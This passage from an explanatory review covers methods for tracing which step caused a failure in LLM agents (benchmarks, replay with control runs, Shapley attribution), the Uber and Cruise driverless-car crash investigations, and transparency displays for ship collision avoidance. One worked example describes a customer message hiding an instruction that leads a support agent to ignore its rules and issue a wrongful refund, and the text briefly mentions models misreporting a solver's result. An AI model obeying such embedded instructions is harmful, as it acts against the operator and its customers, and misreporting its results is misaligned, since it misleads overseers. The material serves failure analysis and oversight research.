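This supports the view that ordinary attributions can't diagnose an agent's failure. But the comparison is uneven, because the attribution method received only six marks for each run while GPT-5 read the whole trace. The reported marks also apply to whole runs, so the study doesn't test whether a model reading the trace can find the right step.

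### Naming the responsible step from the record

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well methods can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

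Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer candidates. A random guess is right 25 per cent of the time with four agents and 2 per cent of the time with fifty steps.

Newer models do only slightly better when they simply read the log. *DeFA* (2026) had three models go through the Who&When runs step by step. They found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps of it in about 60 per cent. Being within three steps is a loose standard for short runs, since it counts up to seven different steps as correct. *ReCast* (2026) tested other recent models the same way, on Who&When and a second benchmark, and they found the exact step in 11 to 32 per cent of cases.

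Specialised methods are more accurate. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures that its developers had labelled by replaying runs and planting errors. The model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent on Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant details from the log before a language model reads it. Its best combination of methods identified the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 50.0 per cent.

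The step that caused a failure is hard to find partly because later steps inherit earlier mistakes. If the shop's agent overlooks the current refund policy, the wrong refund thirty steps later looks much worse than the omission. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". Its method scores each step for signs of error, then passes some of that score back to the earlier steps it seems to depend on.

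The labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a failure often has several plausible causes, while most benchmarks accept only one. It concludes that this limitation largely explains the low scores and that language models are better at the task than they seemed.

*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by creating the failures deliberately. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserts one mistake and lets the run fail. This produced 12,326 failures with a known origin, drawn from 26 sets of tasks. But a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes on its own, and the method can't label a failure that has already happened.

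### Redrawing one step

An engineer can test whether a step mattered in a real failure by changing it and running the agent again. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank the available evidence from weakest to strongest: indirect signals such as progress scores, records of which information fed into later decisions, and replay, which reruns a recorded case from a chosen point with one step changed. The captioning study used a similar method when it reran its pipeline after people had corrected one stage.

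A language model may produce different outputs from the same text, so a single rerun is weak evidence. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore continues the run many times and compares the share of bad outcomes. The software can change a run in five ways: it can have the agent generate a step again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history given to the agent, or switch to another model from that point on.

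Assigning blame to a step relies on letting the agent choose again. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent hides an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that each time the agent reaches the decision, it has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to refund the order.

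| Step at which the agent chooses again | Wrongful refunds | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decides to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because restarting there lets the agent make the decision again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. Here that step is the decision, since the refund followed from it.

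This rule can name only one step, which is misleading if a failure needs two mistakes. To divide the responsibility, Shah uses Shapley values. The steps in a set *S* keep their recorded actions, the agent chooses all the others again, and *v*(*S*) is the resulting probability of failure. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent chooses again. Then

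$$v(\varnothing)=0.09,\qquad v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0.3,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1,$$

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.455.$$

The two values add up to 0.91, the full difference between the recorded run and a completely new one. Restarting at each step in turn would give 0.91 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which together count the same failure almost twice. In a simulated test with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

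This definition avoids the objection that most combinations of components are undefined. A step left out of *S* still happens, but the agent chooses it afresh, so nobody has to run an agent without its perception module.

A milder form of the objection applies when the agent's path changes. If the agent does not look up an order on a second attempt, it makes little sense to hold it to the recorded refund for that order. Shah's tests could not reveal this problem because they used only two artificial models with a few fixed steps and known causes. They show that the calculation works, but not that it finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

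### Replay with a control run

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested replay on actual language-model agents. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds and internal documents. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy next to the current one. A program checks the final state down to the cent of each refund, so no language model has to grade the result.

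Small models, the workers, attempted the tasks. After a failure, the worker tried the same task twice more. The study kept the failure only if at least one of these two attempts also failed and the worker rarely succeeded when it restarted from the recorded run. For each of the 62 remaining failures, the test went as follows:

1. Another model, the diagnoser, read the whole run, knowing only that it had failed. It named one step and one replacement action.
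2. The software restored the state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matched the record exactly.
3. It carried out the replacement action, and the same worker continued alone to the end. It did this five times.
4. As a control, it repeated the worker's original action at the same step and again let the worker continue five times.

The score is the difference between the two success rates. If *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*) is 1 when continuation *j* succeeds after action *a* at step *t*, and 0 otherwise, then for replacement *a*′ and original action *a*ₜ,

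$$\hat\rho=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t).$$

In one failure, the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email left out required details. The 13 diagnosers gave five kinds of answer.

| Replacement | Diagnosers | Success after repair | Success in control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
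| A different new email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Looking up one order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Looking up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| A larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last answer made things worse, because the worker would often have recovered without help. Across the whole test, repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time, so without a control, a diagnoser that guessed would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

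xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points (margin of error 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3, but reached 47.4 when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer. No difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Every diagnoser missed the same five failures.

The scores also show that labels can be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some benchmarks. When they forced one diagnoser to choose the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. They also ranked the models by how often each chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra came first but was only eighth on repairs.

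Diagnosers that could explain a failure afterwards could not always prevent it. Four of them also supervised the same runs as if live, without knowing whether the runs would fail, and could replace one irreversible action. Three scored about as well as they had in diagnosis, but GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 45.2 to 30.6. It tended to step in early and make the worker read something, so the worker could still repeat its mistake later.

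### How much of the sceptical argument survives

Replay measures every kind of mistake by how much it changes the success rate. An engineer can therefore compare a failure to read a policy with a wrong refund, without translating one component's explanation into another's. The measure includes delayed effects because every continuation runs to the end.

Replay, however, does without the component explanations instead of combining them, so *Interpreting Agentic Systems* may still be right that pixel maps and tool logs can't be joined. The engineer learns that a different action at step 43 would have rescued the run, but not why the worker wrote the wrong email. The diagnosers in Canale and Soulis's test also wrote a few sentences about what had gone wrong, but the test scored only their replacement actions. A model could repair a run and still explain the failure wrongly, just as it can misreport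 a solver's correct result.

Overlapping requests remain untested, because each replay involved one worker alone in its own simulated office. The workers were also small models, and one produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried a stronger worker on 210 attempts. Only three of its failures recurred reliably enough to consider, and in the reruns the worker still succeeded at those tasks at least 60 per cent of the time. When a strong agent fails only rarely, repeating the original action may usually work, which leaves little room to measure any improvement from a repair.

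### A repair that works may not fix the cause

A successful replay shows that one change at one point would have made success more likely, but the original mistake may lie elsewhere. Suppose a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis explain that the run could succeed if the worker were made either to read the policy at step 5 or to pay the right amount at step 40, and their score accepts both changes.

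Either repair will do for an operator who needs this customer to get the right refund. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure should care more about step 5, because correcting the amount would leave the agent just as likely to skip the policy again. Shah's rule would tend to pick the later step, because it picks the last point at which the run could still have been saved. An engineer can look for earlier causes by replaying the run from several points and checking what information the agent lacked at each one.

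Replay with one change can also miss a failure that had several independent causes. In Canale and Soulis's test, the 13 failures with at least three kinds of error averaged 13.4 points, compared with 73.5 for the 12 that combined a missing refund with a missing or incomplete email. Correcting one thing at a time may seem to show that nothing mattered, as with the water company's pump, where the plan changed only after both the flag and the repair's value did.

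Editing the agent's history does not undo its actions. If the agent has paid a wrong refund, an engineer can delete the payment from the text the agent reads, but the money is still missing from the simulated account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such a test measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restart from before the payment or correct the account as well as the text.

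Editing an agent's history is still useful for studying the effects of what the agent was shown. In one experiment, researchers presented the same false claim either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. An agent may therefore carry on from its own early mistake partly because the mistake appears as its own.

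### When the rerun is not the same run

All these tests depend on the software being able to restore the situation in which the agent acted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a test environment whose tools fail at random, restoring snapshots of 24 situations five times each. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. Agreement among the copies was therefore not enough to show that the restoration had worked.

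The snapshots didn't save the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls would fail. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they matched one another. Once the researchers restored the position too, every copy matched the original. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so the test doesn't show how often this fault would alter a diagnosis. Still, the result means that engineers need to compare a restored run with the original, not just with other copies.

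A control run doesn't remove this problem. If the repair and the control both start from the same faulty copy, the difference between them is valid for that copy but may not apply to the run that failed. Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by using an environment without randomness and checking every earlier result against the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working situation partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found only three.

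Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how often replays match in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for music, payments and email. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failures in an older collection of runs, without a language model. They tested two versions, one with the declared settings and one that also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, and repeated each as a check.

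| What had to match the record | Declared settings | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

By the strictest standard, the declared settings reproduced only 59 per cent of the runs. Most mismatches came from login tokens, the temporary codes that prove a user has signed in, whose expiry times depend on random numbers. All 41 runs with at most one login matched both under the declared settings and after the resets. Of the 30 runs with more logins, only one matched under the declared settings and 27 matched after the resets.

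The gap between the two versions shrinks from 26 runs to 4 when the printed text doesn't have to match. An engineer who only wants to know whether the recorded actions lead to the same final state can accept this looser standard. That standard is riskier for replaying a live agent, because the agent reads the text and might respond to a difference.

Even the strictest standard can miss a difference that matters later. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run passed every check, although twenty logins had all produced the same token in one and a new token each time in the other. Liu and Lu then ran an extra program that signed out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist in the music app with the first. Where the tokens were identical, signing out had cancelled the first one too, so the change failed. In the other reconstruction, it succeeded. Liu and Lu did not test an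 actual repair. However, a replacement action that relied on an old login could succeed or fail for the same reason, and the engineer would credit or blame the wrong thing.

Outside a simulation, some actions can't be repeated. An email can't be unsent, and an airline's prices may have changed before an engineer investigates. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects and notes that models hosted by outside companies can vary even on their most predictable setting. Liu and Li add that hidden state can't be recovered from the text of a run alone and requires environment snapshots and random seeds. Operators who want to replay failures therefore have to save these while the agent is working, before they know which runs will fail.

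## Two driverless-car crashes reconstructed stage by stage

Nobody can rerun a real crash, so investigators depend on what the car recorded as it drove. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2023, left records detailed enough to trace how each stage's output affected the next. Both cars' software detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

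| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
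| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow gradually |

The software detected her early enough, about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

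The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software used an object's class to predict its path. The class determined the object's likely goal. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to follow that lane. The software predicted the path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever the class changed, the path predictor stopped using the tracking history.

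In an invented example, a woman is 4 metres to the side of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From two recorded positions, the software can calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the path in 4/1.4, or about 2.9, seconds. If this rule leaves only the latest position, the software can locate her but cannot detect that she is moving.

### True reports that leave out the cause

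Each stage could have given a true explanation of its output. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, these would have been:

- **Classifier:** The laser sensor's readings fit a bicycle best.
- **Path predictor:** The object has no tracking history, so its predicted path is stationary.
- **Motion planner:** A stationary object outside the car's path requires no response.

The classifier was wrong, but the other two stages followed their rules. None of the explanations includes the fact that the car had been tracking the same woman for three seconds, because the predictor started over with each new class. An engineer could discover this by reading the reports in order and noticing that the predicted path usually went back to "stationary" when the class changed.

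The rule was only part of the cause. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software did not classify the woman as a pedestrian, it dropped the tracking history, and it could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Keeping the history alone might not have been enough, because the software would still have predicted that a "bicycle" would follow its lane.

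The software could have predicted a crossing from her observed speed if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, because its operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians there and their training covered this situation.

### The braking delay and the operator

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as one in which the car had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase its braking faster than a set limit, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began.

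After the delay, the car would brake up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. At the start of the delay the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even with immediate braking at the limit, its stopping distance would have been

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27\text{ metres}.$$

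The planner could therefore have truthfully reported that the permitted braking would not prevent the collision, but that report would not have shown whether braking could make it less severe. By the same calculation, braking at the limit from the start would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph. The reduction would have been much smaller in practice, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase.

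The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, and about five months before the crash Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

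The rule about tracking history appears in the NTSB's analysis but not in its statement of probable cause. That statement reasonably explains why the operator did not intervene, but an engineer who wants to know why the software didn't brake earlier needs the analysis.

### What would have prevented the collision?

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking or steering in time to avoid her.

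Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

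Uber ran the crash's sensor data through software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, but it also allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and included other changes. The test suggests that the updates together would have prevented the collision, but it cannot show how much the history rule contributed. To measure that, an engineer would have to replay the same data with only that rule changed.

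Any one of several changes would probably have saved the woman, so the blame is as hard to divide as it was for the blender caption.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

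Before the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software had correctly classified and tracked both. The paths predicted by the prediction stage indicated a possible collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, and neither did.

Exponent considers this a contributing factor but doubts that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. It would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would not have driven on afterwards.

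| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | Stopped for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | Started moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Began an immediate stop because of a mismatch in wheel rotation |
| 8.8 | Came to rest |

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

The car drove on because one component passed a wrong value to another. The collision detector used the object's latest tracked position to determine where an impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that supplied this position could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the frontal impact as a side impact.

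The software classified the impact as less severe, so instead of an emergency stop it chose an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

A faithful explanation of the software's choice would be "The car pulled over because it had a side impact and was not yet in an acceptable place to stop," even though both reasons were false descriptions of the street. An investigator could discover these errors by comparing the recorded values with the video and the actual lane.

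Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Under the rules Exponent describes, correcting either error would apparently have kept the car where it was. Rerunning the software with one error corrected at a time would test this. Cruise blacked out many technical details in the public version of the analysis, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

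As in Tempe, the software struggled to classify the woman consistently just before the impact. That inconsistency contributed to the Tempe crash, but Exponent rules it out as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle like a pedestrian, so a change between "pedestrian" and "unknown object" made no difference to the response.

### What Cruise told the regulators

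The company's first account of the crash was incomplete for a different reason, since its staff soon had accurate information about the dragging. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that after the impact the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath it. He inferred this from technical data before he had the full video. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators.

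Staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that morning. They planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, assuming the video would show what had happened without further explanation. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody told either agency that the car had dragged the woman. NHTSA received the full video a few hours later.

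The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, while most of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting say they showed the full video. A forensic review of the engineer's computer could not establish which video he had played, although Exponent could time the car's movements to a hundredth of a second.

Cruise also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The car did stop, but for less than a tenth of a second. The communications team didn't know about the dragging when it drafted the statement, but kept sending the statement out after senior members of the team found out. This is a failure of narration, like a language model's misleading report of a correct solver result.

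The first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency required details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The second, a week later, said there were no updates. Only the third, in November, stated that the car had pulled the woman forward.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting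 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is stronger evidence than the earlier conclusion of a firm that Cruise had hired.

### What investigators needed from the records

Both investigations depended on time-stamped records of the values passed between components. If Uber's car had saved only its last classification and predicted path, the record would have shown a bicycle in the car's lane. Investigators could have learned from this that the software recognised the danger too late, but not that it had repeatedly discarded the woman's earlier positions.

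Investigators also needed to know which rules the software was following at the time of the crash. The NTSB recorded the exact software version in the car. Uber later changed how the software handled tracking history and emergencies, so a test of the new version alone would not have reproduced the fault. In San Francisco, the value "side impact" explained the car's movement only when combined with the rule that selected the manoeuvre.

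Records and rules show how the software reached its decision. To find out which changes would have prevented the harm, investigators also needed simulations, reruns and calculations of stopping distance. The assumptions behind each test limit what it can show. For example, Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and Uber tested its software changes together.

Neither programme continued in its original form. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and that another developer has since acquired its self-driving unit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid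 off 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

This kind of evidence can remain available when a system uses more machine learning. Cruise predicted paths with a single deep-learning model, and Exponent could examine them because the model passed them to a separate planner. A network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking may have no such values to record. Its developers could train it to also output object classes and paths, but these could be accurate without having influenced the steering. Investigators would have to change the network's input or internal values and rerun it to find out what influenced the steering.

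## What ship navigators gain from seeing each stage of a collision-avoidance system

Someone supervising an automated ship could see the values that pass between the stages of its collision-avoidance system while there is still time to act. They may have only minutes to read them, whereas investigators can spend months reading such values after a car crash. The shipping industry expects operators in control centres on land to monitor automated ships and take over when necessary.

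A collision-avoidance system detects nearby vessels, works out which ones pose a risk and proposes a change of course or speed. It has to follow the international collision regulations, which determine whether a ship must give way or stand on (keep its course and speed).

### Three layers for four stages

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides a collision-avoidance system's work into four stages, based on a model of how people process information. It presents a design for a radar screen that shows the results of the first three stages as layers.

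| Stage | What the system does | What the layer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Collects data about its surroundings | A marker and a first classification for every vessel, and the state of the sensors |
| Analysing | Works out which vessels matter and where the ship can go | The vessel on a collision course in red, other relevant vessels in orange, the type of encounter and the room to manoeuvre |
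| Planning | Chooses a manoeuvre | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next course and speed, and whether the ship will give way |
| Acting | Carries out the manoeuvre | No separate layer |

The layers appear in reverse order, starting with planning, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. In one example of two ships meeting head-on, the planning layer shows that the navigator's own ship will give way by turning 12 degrees to the right. The analysing layer adds the vessels and limits the system considered, and the detecting layer adds all the remaining data. The team expected showing everything at once to overload the supervisor. To decide what to include, it drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

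The layers mostly show interface values, each of which helps to explain the next stage. For example, the red vessel helps to explain the turn. But the screen doesn't show why the system classified a vessel as it did.

Suppose a fishing boat with its nets out approaches from the left, and the system classifies it as an ordinary motor vessel. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right has to give way, so the system concludes that the boat must give way and the ship can stand on. In fact, a motor vessel has to keep clear of a boat that is fishing. The planning layer shows "stand on", and the analysing layer gives reasoning that would be correct if the boat were an ordinary motor vessel. A navigator can discover that the label is wrong by looking at the boat, but not by studying the layers.

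### Measuring awareness and workload

Researchers usually divide situation awareness into three levels: noticing what is relevant, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In SAGAT, a common test, researchers pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask participants questions, such as which vessel is on a collision course. Participants rate their own awareness in SART, another common test.

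The two tests can give different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which a more informative display improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. The paper suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness instead of the awareness itself.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental and physical effort. Others track how long people look at the display, or how well they perform a second task at the same time.

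A high awareness score can mean that a navigator understands the system's conclusions or the actual situation at sea. If a stage wrongly classifies a fishing boat as a motor vessel, a navigator who gives the same answer has understood the system but is wrong about the boat. When the system works properly, the same answer is correct for both, so an experiment without faults can't distinguish the two kinds of awareness.

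### The experiment with 34 navigators

In their main experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The display had four levels of transparency, which showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

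The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In the situations the team developed for this research, complex traffic meant that an obstacle, such as a buoy or another ship, prevented some manoeuvres.

| Measure | Effect of showing more | Effect of complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and planned actions | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

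Greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic on understanding, the second level of awareness. This is the most useful result for designers, because supervisors most need to follow the system's reasoning in complex traffic.

The main drawback is the extra reading time, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applications where time is short. A navigator whose ship will turn in six minutes may have enough time to read three layers, but the safety operator in Tempe would have had only a few seconds.

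The experiment measured how well navigators understood the system, using situations without technical failures. When the team tested its display designs with two other navigators, it also asked them how the system would solve each conflict rather than how they would. The results are therefore good evidence that layers help professionals follow a working system, but they don't show whether a navigator would notice the misclassified fishing boat.

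### Evidence from aircraft, military vehicles and power stations

The group's 2022 review covers 17 experiments on displays that show how an automated system works. None took place at sea, and more than half concerned military tasks. The displays' effects depended on the operator's role.

| Operator's role | Experiments | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, with no change in workload |
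| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Unclear |

The first row provides some evidence that people can catch errors. In three experiments, operators accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, while one experiment found no effect. In some of these tasks, however, participants checked the proposals against criteria or limits that the researchers had given them, so they could recognise a bad plan without asking whether its input data were true. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the task.

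*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the wider research similarly. Transparency usually helps people decide when to accept advice, but some studies found no benefit, and in others people made worse decisions because they became more inclined to agree with the system.

The most realistic experiments in the review involved licensed operators of nuclear power stations. Skraaning and Jamieson report three of them in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. Operators reported a lower workload, responded faster to disturbances and detected more departures from normal operation.

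In the third, a program carried out procedures for the whole plant, and separate displays listed its current and past activities. Operators detected fewer departures from normal and checked the system's information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the program at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This supports the decision to draw the ship's layers on the radar picture, where the navigator is already looking. The faults in these experiments were disturbances in the plant, so even this study doesn't show whether operators can find an error in one of the automation's stages.

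### Better predictions and more passive navigators

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) found less consistent benefits in a later simulator study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators, measuring situation awareness with SAGAT and asking about satisfaction.

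Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Van de Merwe co-wrote this study, so it is not an independent check of the earlier experiment.

Passive decision-making is a reason to aim for more than awareness. A supervisor who can predict the ship's next turn may feel less need to ask whether it is the right one. The reported results concern awareness and satisfaction, so they don't show whether the more passive participants would also have missed errors.

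### A confidence figure that did not improve decisions

Another way to prevent over-reliance is to tell people how confident the system is. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tried this in a simple collision-avoidance game, described in *When Transparency Fails* (2022) and more fully in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025).

In an online game, 56 psychology undergraduates each steered a ship past another with help from an aid called Caskade, which recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The researchers made Caskade recommend the wrong turn in 8 of the 32 situations that required a turn. Half the students also saw a confidence figure.

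| Difficulty | Correct recommendations | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 9 | 75–80% |
| Medium | 8 of 11 | 70–74% |
| Hard | 7 of 12 | 65–69% |

To judge whether the figure helped, it is not enough to count how often students followed the advice. They should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, so the better measure is the gap between the two rates:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{follow}\mid\text{correct advice})-P(\text{follow}\mid\text{wrong advice}).$$

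| | With confidence figure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Gap | 15.6 points | 23.2 points |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The figure did not measurably help students separate good advice from bad, and those who saw it did slightly worse. It also had no detectable effect on students' trust in the aid or on the distance between the ships.

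How the aid expressed its confidence may be part of the reason. Its accuracy ranged from 58 per cent on hard problems to 100 per cent on easy ones, but the confidence it displayed ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent. A student who saw "67 per cent" in one situation and "78 per cent" in another had little reason to treat them differently. Students in both groups also followed the advice less often on hard problems, so they may already have noticed from the feedback where the aid went wrong.

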